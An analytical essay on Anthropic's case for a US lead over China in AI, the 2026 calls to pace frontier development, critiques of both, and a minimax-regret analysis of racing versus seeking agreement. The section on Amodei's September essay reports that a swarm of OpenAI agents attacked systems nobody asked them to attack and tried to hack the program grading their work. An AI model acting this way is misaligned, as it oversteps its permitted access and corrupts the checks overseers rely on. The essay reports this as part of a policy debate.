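Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and has explained why in more detail than most others who agree. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes one future in which the United States leads by a wide margin and another in which China has nearly caught up. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

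### The argument for a large lead

Anthropic's argument starts from access to advanced chips, which it calls the most important ingredient of AI. It thinks that talent, data and clever algorithms count for little without enough chips. More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments and so find better algorithms. American and allied companies make the best chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. Anthropic cites a forecast that China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

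Chinese laboratories have stayed close anyway, which Anthropic attributes largely to loopholes. Smugglers bring banned chips into China, and prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies also use banned chips in foreign data centres, because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. And they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from better models and train their own on them, a practice called distillation.

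Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed these routes. The company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power by that year. With such a lead, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic says a lead of that size would make safety easier. When two countries are nearly level, companies release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. A country far ahead can take more care and bargain with Beijing over safety from a stronger position.

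Near-parity, by contrast, would let authoritarian governments shape the rules. China would sell cheap, adequate AI around the world and adopt AI faster in its own economy and army. Anthropic also fears that AI will remove the need for human enforcers, which has always limited repression.

In its two scenarios, Anthropic mostly compares a large American lead with a small one, which is roughly what the United States has now. Anthropic warns in the introduction that China could end up "even overtaking America", but in the detailed scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind.

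### How far ahead the United States is

In May Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and admitted that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, which compares models across many tests, had estimated early in the year that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Anthropic doesn't explain where the 12 to 24 months come from, but a rough calculation gives a figure in that range. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much AI computing power as China. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year, a country with an eleventh as much would be about 21 months behind. By the same calculation, the gap would be seven months if China had nearly half of America's computing power.

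The effect of stricter controls depends on how China is making up most of its shortage. If it is doing so through smuggling, rented chips and distillation, closing the loopholes could bring the gap close to 21 months. Stricter controls would achieve much less if China is relying mostly on good engineering, along with ideas that American laboratories publish. Anthropic argues that Chinese innovation has not been enough to overcome the shortage, but does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

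Few experts have given probabilities for who will lead. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Anthropic reports that other Chinese executives also expect to fall further behind because they lack chips. Executives who want to buy American chips have a reason to sound pessimistic, but they also know their own laboratories well.

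Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, thought China could catch up as soon as 2026, but it had not done so by early December. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, quotes him approvingly in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

### The numbers that the paper leaves out

Anthropic does not estimate how likely tighter controls are to produce the large lead, or how likely China is to catch up without them. It does not assign a value to either future or estimate the loss-of-control risk for either country. It also leaves out the possibility that China would respond to a growing American lead with force, or that an American president or company would use the lead to seize power.

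The most important missing number is the value of near-parity. Suppose, in an invented example, that a large American lead is worth 0.8 and a Chinese lead 0.6. Both values already account for the risk of losing control of AI. Without tighter controls, a large American lead has a 30% chance, near-parity 60% and a Chinese lead 10%. With tighter controls, assuming they work well, the chances are 60%, 35% and 5%.

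| Value of near-parity | Expected value without tighter controls | With them | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.660 | 0.720 | 8.3 points |
| 0.72 | 0.732 | 0.762 | 3.9 points |
| 0.80 | 0.780 | 0.790 | 1.3 points |
| 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0 points |

The controls justify a good deal of added danger if near-parity is as bad as a Chinese lead, but achieve little if near-parity is as good as a large American lead. Someone who thinks a balance of power would stop either country from dominating the world could rate near-parity above 0.84, and should then oppose the controls even if they add no risk.

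### The coalition of democracies

Amodei (2024) had already made this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he proposed an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the resources needed to build it. The coalition would then use AI to achieve military superiority, while offering to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries might find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

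Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in an essay, *The Hopium Wars*. The strategy assumes that the coalition can control what it builds, and Tegmark argued that nobody knows how to do that. He called the contest a "suicide race" because, in his view, everyone loses if anyone builds AI that can't be controlled. He wanted each country to stop its own companies from building such AI, out of self-interest, and to compete to build safer AI tools instead.

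If Tegmark is right about the risk, the choice of leader hardly matters. In the original worked example, raising A's chance of leading from 60% to 70% added 0.02 to the expected value. With a 90% risk of losing control whoever leads, it adds only 0.002. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would add about 0.007, more than three times as much.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely sympathetic review, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Careful work can clearly make today's models safer,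 but Tegmark and Amodei disagree about whether the same methods will control systems far more capable than their makers. Good results with present models can't settle that question.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, compared the May paper to religious dogma. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he identified seven assumptions that he considered unfounded.

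One is that everything will be decided within about two years. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and Ding points out that the date has since slipped to 2028. The date matters because export controls have a long-term drawback. They encourage China to make its own advanced chips and to rearrange its supply chains so that future controls can't affect them. Suppose the controls add 0.03 to the expected value if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and subtract 0.02 if it takes a decade or more. Then they are worth having only if the early arrival is at least 40% likely.

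The best answer came from one of Ding's readers, who complained that Ding barely considers whether AI could speed up its own development. Ding wrote in May, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This is a strong reason to take the early date seriously.

Very capable AI could still take a long time to change the balance of power, and this is the subject Ding knows best. Anthropic wrote that a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics. He also describes three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. An army or a whole economy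 would have far more to reorganise than a team of three.

Hacking is probably the best counterexample, because a few specialists can use a better model as soon as they have it. Firefox's developers, who had early access to Claude Mythos, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same access might have found many of those bugs first. Ding concedes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model, Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might have given Beijing early access to it. But he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

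Ding's argument is stronger on ordinary business use. Anthropic expects that if China's AI were nearly as good as America's, China would adopt it faster, but Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate.

He also objects that Anthropic describes only two futures, and that a China which keeps pace in AI would not necessarily spread repression around the world. People once wrongly expected the internet to make countries democratic, and he thinks Anthropic makes the reverse mistake by expecting Chinese AI to spread repression. American and Chinese technologies do not form separate blocs either, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

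Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, and contrasting two futures is a reasonable way to show what a policy might change. But it omits other futures, including an agreement between the two countries, an American lead that ends in a seizure of power and an American lead that ends in loss of control. These omissions make the policy look better than it is. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, also examines two American policies: strict enforcement of the controls and a more transactional approach to China. However, it treats a path between them as more likely than either.

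Ding's objection about safety may be the most important, though it is in a footnote. He isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that additional teams can sometimes reduce the danger of a race. That finding concerns the number of teams, so it is little help in judging how far ahead one of them should be. The best reply to Ding is Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader who is a year ahead can stop to fix a problem and still be first.

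That reply works only if the leader is a single actor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another as well as with China, so a company that stopped for three months would lose ground to its American rivals however far behind China was. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. A national lead therefore provides time for safety only if the American companies agree to use it that way, or the government makes them.

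Ding adds that tighter chip controls will make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, particularly if inspectors later need devices built into the chips to check that both sides are keeping an agreement. He accepts that the controls might still be worth it, but thinks Anthropic should admit this drawback.

### What the leader would do with two years

Gwern's question about what follows an American victory applies to the lead of 12 to 24 months. China will have the same AI by 2030 unless the United States does something in that time that China can't undo.

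Anthropic argues that the lead would grow. Better AI would help design still better AI, other countries would join the stronger side, and the coalition would set the world's rules. The paper describes a continuing contest for advantage and warns that calling it a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. If leads do compound this way, two years could settle a great deal.

A two-year lead protects other countries from Chinese power much better than it protects people in China. The worst thing Anthropic fears from China is automated repression, and most of the victims would be Chinese. If the Communist Party gets the AI needed for this two years late, it can still use it on its own citizens. To prevent that, the United States would have to use its lead to change how China is governed or to keep powerful AI from it permanently, and the paper proposes neither.

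China might also act before America does. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American programme while it still could. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. It might once it exists, but the dangerous period would be the years when China is watching that advantage grow.

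### The call to slow down

On 4 June, within weeks of the May paper, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Its reason was that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight. In another essay that month, The Decoder reports, Amodei still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would wall themselves off from autocracies.

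On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nearly half of the first signers worked at Anthropic. In a single sentence, reproduced in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for a slowdown.

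In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and said that the industry must slow down now, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

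He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety promises.
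- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and outside evaluators had started work there by November. The November essay proposes legislation that would include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, but it still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

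### How people reacted

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. But President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Within the same few days, China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering and of trying to hold China back.

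Others suspected his motives. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. In the Global Times article, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that Amodei wants to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. The same suspicion applies to the wider argument for beating China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

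Anthropic stands to gain from export controls, which hurt its Chinese competitors. It would probably lose money from a slowdown that stopped it from extending its lead over OpenAI, unless the slowdown also kept its rivals behind it. A company's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check the argument more carefully, and readers can see the weak points in this one without guessing at Anthropic's motives.

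### Whether the slowdown relies on the lead

The September essay keeps nearly all of the May argument. Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would take risks of losing control of their AI that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily. He still wants to restrict chips and stop distillation, and expects these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes an interview from the same week in which he described his position on China as "hawkish".

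The slowdown also depends on the lead. As Bauschard summarises the essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In May the lead was something to extend and to bargain with, and in September it was also a source of time for safety work.

The May paper mostly attributes the danger to China and to competition with it, but in September Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. He no longer expected a lead over China to be enough to make American companies careful, so he also asked for outside evaluators and common limits.

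But the US lead may be too short for a slowdown. If the United States is seven months ahead, it can't slow down for a year or two without falling behind. The controls are supposed to widen the lead over three to five years, but Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months, so the United States would need the extra time before the controls had produced it.

A slowdown would use up less of the lead if it slowed China too. *America First*, a self-described speculative blog essay, suggests that if Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, coordination among American companies might be enough to slow China too. If each month of American delay also held China back by half a month, a seven-month lead would last through 14 months of delay. But Amodei wants to stop China from copying American models, and an American slowdown would hold China back less if it copied less.

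Whether to slow down by more than the lead allows depends on the value of a Chinese-led future. Suppose a slowdown lowers the American chance of leading from 80% to 60%, an American-led future is worth 0.8 if humans keep control, and both countries run the same risk of losing control. The table shows how much the slowdown would have to reduce that risk to be worthwhile.

| Risk without a slowdown | Chinese future worth 0.6 | Worth 0.3 | Worth 0 |
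|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 15.6% | below 6.7% | impossible |
| 40% | below 36.7% | below 30% | below 20% |
| 60% | below 57.8% | below 53.3% | below 46.7% |

Bessent had said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which implies a value of about 0 for the Chinese future. Someone who believes this and puts the risk at 20% should refuse such a slowdown even if it made AI perfectly safe. For someone who values the Chinese future at 0.6, lowering the risk by less than five percentage points would be enough to justify the slowdown. Amodei's limit on the slowdown makes sense for someone who fears both a Chinese lead and a loss of control, because slowing within the lead should only slightly reduce the chance of staying ahead.

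To slow down for longer, the United States would need China to slow down too. The White House and Beijing made some progress by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents after President Xi's visit in September. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the official dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

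The export controls could help or hinder such a deal. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times, finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that makes it permanently second, but that the threat of throttling its progress could persuade it to accept a mutual one. Such a threat works only if the United States is willing to lift it in return. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place during the talks, so Beijing would be agreeing both to slow down and to fall further behind.

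## Minimax regret applied to racing or seeking agreement

Amodei, Bessent and Tegmark recommend different policies largely because they disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how bad a future led by China would be. A government may have to act before anyone settles either question. With minimax regret, it can choose without deciding who is right, by picking the policy whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the policy that turns out best, is smallest.

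### From Wald's rule to Savage's

The statistician Abraham Wald developed an older rule, now usually called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Wald (1949) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that such a choice exists for a wide class of statistical problems. The proof uses the theory of two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and treats the unknown facts as if a hostile opponent had chosen them. Wald thought the rule reasonable when nobody has prior probabilities for the facts, according to a passage quoted in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski 2019).

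Savage (1972, first published 1954) uses a ladder example in *The Foundations of Statistics* to show what is wrong with maximin. The ladder's owner suspects it may be dangerously defective. Replacing it loses 1 unit of value whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. The worst outcome is −1 for replacing it and −10 for using it, so an owner who follows maximin replaces it.

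Savage objects that no test of the ladder, however favourable, would change this. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who trusts the test will still use it 5% of the time, which makes the average result −1.45. That is worse than −1, so under maximin the owner ignores the test.

Savage's remedy was to compare each result with the best one available in the same case. Throwing away a sound ladder gives up 2 units, the difference between −1 and 1. The largest regret is therefore 2 for always throwing the ladder away and 0.45 for trusting the test, so under minimax regret the owner trusts the test. The choice between maximin and minimax regret matters for AI because a government that followed maximin might ignore good inspections or intelligence simply because they could be wrong.

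If *w*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in case *s*, the rule is to choose the option that achieves

$$\min_a \; \max_s \; \left[\max_b w(b,s) - w(a,s)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the regret of option *a* in one case. The analyst finds the largest regret for each option, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Savage preferred the word "loss" because "regret" suggests that people will find out what they missed. If people lost control over AI, they might not survive to find out.

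### Racing or seeking agreement in four cases

The following example uses invented numbers, close to those in niplav's model. The United States can race, which gives it a 70% chance of leading, or it can stop racing and seek an agreement with China. The agreement has a 20% chance of producing a joint project worth 0.98. If it fails, China leads without a race. An American-led future is worth 0.95 if humans keep control, and a Chinese-led one is worth *v*. With *d* as the loss-of-control risk in a race and *e* as the risk when China leads without one, the expected values are:

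$$\text{Racing} = (1-d)(0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3v)$$

$$\text{Seeking agreement} = 0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8(1-e)v$$

Analysts disagree about whether *v* is 0.85 or 0.3, and about how large the risks are. If AI is fairly easy to control, *d* is 10% and *e* is 5%. If it is hard to control, *d* is 40% and *e* is 25%.

| Case | Racing | Seeking agreement | Regret of racing | Regret of seeking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
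| Low risk, *v* = 0.85 | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Low risk, *v* = 0.3 | 0.680 | 0.424 | 0 | 0.256 |
| High risk, *v* = 0.85 | 0.552 | 0.706 | 0.154 | 0 |
| High risk, *v* = 0.3 | 0.453 | 0.376 | 0 | 0.077 |

Racing has its largest regret, 0.154, when AI is hard to control and China would have governed well. Seeking agreement has its largest regret, 0.256, when AI is easy to control and China governs badly. Under minimax regret, the United States should therefore race. Maximin gives the same answer, because the worst value is 0.453 for racing and 0.376 for seeking agreement.

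### How the extreme estimates decide the answer

In this example the largest regret always falls at one end of each range, so the choice depends on the ends of the ranges and not on estimates in the middle.

| Change to the example | Largest regret of racing | Largest regret of seeking agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.256 |
| Lowest *v* is 0.55, not 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.133 |
| Highest risk in a race is 60%, not 40% | 0.338 | 0.256 |
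| Chance of a joint project is 35%, not 20% | 0.205 | 0.151 |
| The two risks can vary separately | 0.290 | 0.304 |

Each of the middle three changes reverses the choice, and the last one nearly does. The last change adds the cases in which racing is dangerous but an unhurried China is safe, and in which racing is safe but an unhurried China is careless. People hold both views, so there is no good reason to leave these cases out.

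The second row matters most for in-group bias. Under minimax regret, the United States should seek agreement if the lowest value that anyone admits for a Chinese-led future is above about 0.51, and race if it is below that. Someone who dislikes China doesn't have to persuade the government that 0.3 is likely, only that it belongs on the list of possible values. One biased estimate can therefore decide the policy by itself, whereas in an expected value calculation it would shift an average. An analyst who opposes racing can get the same power by insisting that its risk might be 60%.

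Savage saw this problem in a version of the rule for groups. The members share values but disagree about probabilities, and they choose the option that minimizes the largest loss any member expects. Savage called this "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. If ninety-nine analysts put *v* between 0.55 and 0.85 and one puts it at 0.3, the group races. Savage also pointed out that members might lie about their estimates to get the decision they want.

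Savage responded by leaving out opinions that nearly everyone in the field would call absurd. That would exclude very little here, because a value of 0.3 follows from moral views that many thoughtful people hold, and Bessent's remarks imply a value of about 0.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets a stricter test. The list of cases is subjective, but analysts should make it credible by combining plausible theory with the available data. Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in this way, treating each of several credible climate models as possibly correct. Those models rest on shared physics, and scientists can at least compare them with past temperatures, but nobody has a comparable set of models for life under a Chinese superintelligence.

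Manski also wants society to supply the values and researchers to supply the possible facts. The number *v* depends on both how the Chinese Communist Party would govern and how much democracy is worth, so it mixes facts with values. A government could reduce the temptation to choose convenient limits for *v* by having people with opposing views agree on the range before anyone calculates the regrets. They might agree on a range so wide that it includes both 0 and 1, but then at least everyone would know that the choice of range determined the policy.

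### Splitting the difference

A government could also choose between the two policies at random, with set probabilities. Savage, following Wald, allowed such mixtures. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when either of two options could turn out better, some mixture of them has a lower maximum regret than either option alone. In the original example, the best mixture is a 62% probability of racing and a 38% probability of seeking agreement. Its maximum average regret is 0.096, compared with 0.154 for racing.

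Manski argues for mixing because it limits two opposite errors. A health service that doesn't know which of two treatments is better can give each to some of its patients, so that it can't choose wrongly for all of them. But the United States can't have 62% of the country race while the rest seeks agreement. If it tosses a weighted coin, it still ends up with one policy and may suffer that policy's full regret. Few voters would accept a coin toss to decide whether to race for superintelligence, and for most people that would be reason enough to reject it.

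Slowing down while ahead is a real policy that lies between the two. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of leading to a joint project, because China has less reason to accept a deal while the United States is still competing. If there is no deal, the United States leads with probability *p*, and the loss-of-control risk is *f*, whoever leads:

$$\text{Slowing} = 0.1 \times 0.98 + 0.9(1-f)\left(0.95p + (1-p)v\right)$$

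Let *f* be 7% if AI is fairly easy to control and 30% if it is hard to control. Both values are a little below the risks of a race. The value of *p* depends on how far ahead the United States is when it slows down. The table gives results for a 60% and a 30% chance of leading, with regrets measured against the best of all three policies.

| Case | Slowing, *p* = 60% | Regret | Slowing, *p* = 30% | Regret |
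|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, *v* = 0.85 | 0.860 | 0 | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Low risk, *v* = 0.3 | 0.676 | 0.004 | 0.512 | 0.167 |
| High risk, *v* = 0.85 | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.652 | 0.054 |
| High risk, *v* = 0.3 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.043 |

If slowing down lowers the chance of leading by only ten percentage points, its largest regret is 0.035, less than a quarter of racing's. It is the best policy in two cases and close to the best in the other two. Even if it did not reduce the loss-of-control risk, its largest regret would be 0.117, because it keeps a small chance of a deal, which racing would eliminate. When the three risks vary separately, its largest regret is 0.171, compared with just over 0.30 for each of the other policies.

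If slowing down would leave a country with a 30% chance of leading, the maximum regret from slowing down is about 0.167, slightly higher than the 0.154 from racing. Slowing down does better than racing only if the chance of leading stays above about 32%. That threshold is fairly low, but a country with a seven-month lead that slowed down for two years might fall below it. If the lowest value allowed for *v* is 0.55, slowing down has the smallest maximum regret, 0.088, even with a 30% chance of leading.

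Savage thought minimax regret was most acceptable when the largest regret of the chosen option was small compared with what other serious options put at risk. A person could then tell any critic that the chosen option could not lose much, whoever turned out to be right. Slowing down with a 60% chance of leading meets this condition, but racing in the two-option example does not, since its regret of 0.154 is more than half of the alternative's. Someone who picks racing there solely because of the rule is accepting a large possible mistake to avoid a larger one.

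### Adding an option that nobody would choose

The best-known objection to minimax regret comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who showed in 1954 that adding an option can change the choice between the others even when nobody picks the new one. Savage compared it to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the problem as "very widespread" when people use regret. Removing an option can also change the choice, as in an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) where removing one of four actions breaks a tie between two of the others. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because the worst outcome of an option is the same whatever else is available.

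This can easily happen in the AI example. Suppose that the lowest admitted *v* is 0.55 and the choice is between racing and seeking agreement. The largest regret is 0.154 for racing and 0.133 for seeking agreement, so under minimax regret the United States should seek agreement. An official now adds a third option, an emergency programme with a 95% chance of leading and a loss-of-control risk of 12% if AI is easy to control or 60% if it is hard. The programme would be very good if AI were easy to control and China governed badly, and terrible if AI were hard to control.

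| Policy | Largest regret without the emergency programme | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Seeking agreement | 0.133 | 0.204 |
| Emergency programme | – | 0.328 |

The emergency programme has by far the largest regret, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the best possible result in the case where seeking agreement does worst. That increases the regret of seeking agreement, so the United States switches to an ordinary race. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding an option has no effect if another option beats it in every case. The emergency programme has an effect because it would be the best choice in one of the four cases.

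Manski replies that choosing consistently from different lists is not valuable in itself, and that what matters is how well people do. Minimax regret doesn't lead them to an option that is worse than another in every case, except sometimes when options tie, and then they can avoid it. In a 2008 working paper, he added that decision-makers need only choose well from the options they have. Savage defended the rule more modestly, claiming only that it was sometimes a practical rule of thumb. Chernoff's examples refute the stronger claim that it finds the best option. Groups might naturally change their choice when an option is added. For example, a banquet committee about to order chicken could compromise on duck after hearing that goose was available.

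Manski's reply is convincing for someone who faces a fixed list, such as a doctor with two licensed treatments. But officials write a government's list of AI policies, and an official who wants a race could add an extreme programme to make the ordinary race look like the safest choice, without lying about any number. A longer list gives some protection in this example. If the list also includes slowing down with a 60% chance of leading, that option remains the choice after the official adds the emergency programme, and its largest regret is 0.059.

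### Ignoring how likely each case is

Minimax regret also ignores how likely each case is. Savage imagined someone in the 1950s being offered an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and losing causes as much regret as refusing it and missing a win, so under minimax regret the person should toss a fair coin to decide. Almost anyone at the time would have refused the bet, because such rapid change seemed very unlikely.

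In the original AI example, suppose that high and low risk are equally likely. Seeking agreement then has the higher expected value as long as the chance that *v* is 0.3 is below about 34%. If that chance is 10%, seeking agreement is better by about 0.06. The minimax choice is still to race, and would be even if the chance were one in a million.

Minimax regret does not really avoid probabilities either. Its best mixture of racing and seeking agreement is also one that an expected-value calculation would allow for someone who gave a 38% chance to low risk with a bad Chinese future, a 62% chance to high risk with a good one, and no chance to the other two cases. The possible losses determine those percentages, and evidence about China or AI affects them only by setting the limits. Someone who refuses to guess a probability because the evidence is too weak may not want to act as if they believed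 these.

This is an extreme form of the ambiguity aversion that Ellsberg found with the urn, where people prefer bets with known odds. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes a version of it among the axioms for minimax regret: if two options are both acceptable, so is any mixture of them. Many people who dislike unknown odds would still give some weight to the middle of the range. However, minimax regret is less pessimistic than maximin, because missing a very good outcome also counts as a regret.

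A government can use the probabilities that people agree on and leave the rest open. Manski describes a version of the rule that does this by minimising the largest average regret. The example already treats the 70% chance of winning a race as known. Suppose the parties also agree that the chance of *v* being 0.3 is between 5% and 25%, but disagree about whether AI is easy to control. The largest average regret is then 0.146 for racing and 0.064 for seeking agreement. The rule now favours seeking agreement, which reverses the original result, so even a rough agreement about probabilities can be useful.

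Savage eventually abandoned the rule. In the preface to the second edition, written in 1971, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and argued for personal probabilities. Manski still defends minimax regret for people who cannot find probabilities they believe in. He argues that when no option is best in every case, nobody can show that a choice is optimal, only that it is "reasonable". That standard is sensible, but it does not settle whether to race or seek agreement in the original example, because racing is reasonable by minimax regret and seeking agreement is reasonable by many expected-value calculations.

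### Choosing what is good enough

Robust satisficing is less sensitive to extreme cases than minimax regret. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be "good enough" and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine it as a rule for decisions about the distant future.

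Mogensen and Thorstad compare the analyst's possible probability estimates to the members of a committee. Rules based only on the most pessimistic member, or only on the most pessimistic and most optimistic, ignore the other members. Under robust satisficing, each member approves every option whose expected value reaches a threshold, and the option with the most approvals wins. This resembles approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like.

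They prefer approval voting to counting how often each option comes first. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% want only the tax, so the combined policy wins. If somebody then splits the combined policy into one version with generous subsidies and another with smaller ones, the two may each get 30% of the votes, and the tax wins. With approval voting, supporters of the combined policy can back both versions.

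The threshold has to be a fixed value for this to work. Many analysts who use robust satisficing count an option as good enough if its regret is small. This brings back Chernoff's problem, because adding an option can change the regret of the others. Mogensen and Thorstad add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero. Likewise, if every available policy led to certain loss of control over AI, none of them would have any regret.

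The next table applies a fixed threshold to the original four cases, with slowing down at a 60% chance of leading.

| Lowest acceptable value | Cases in which racing is good enough | Seeking agreement | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Slowing down ties with racing at a threshold of 0.45 and does best at 0.50 and 0.60. Seeking agreement does best at 0.70. Adding the emergency programme would not change any of these counts. But someone has to choose the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to say whether a future worth 0.65 is good enough. An advocate who can't influence the list of options could argue about the threshold instead.

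Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously the objection that counting cases looks like assigning probabilities again, because an analyst who says an option is good enough in most cases must decide how much each case counts. They suggest that this problem can be avoided when the cases are probability estimates. If the evidence doesn't support any single estimate, none of them is the correct one, and the share of estimates that favor an option isn't the probability that the option is right. They admit that this is harder to maintain when the cases are possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. The four cases here are mostly of that kind, since AI is either hard to control or it isn't.

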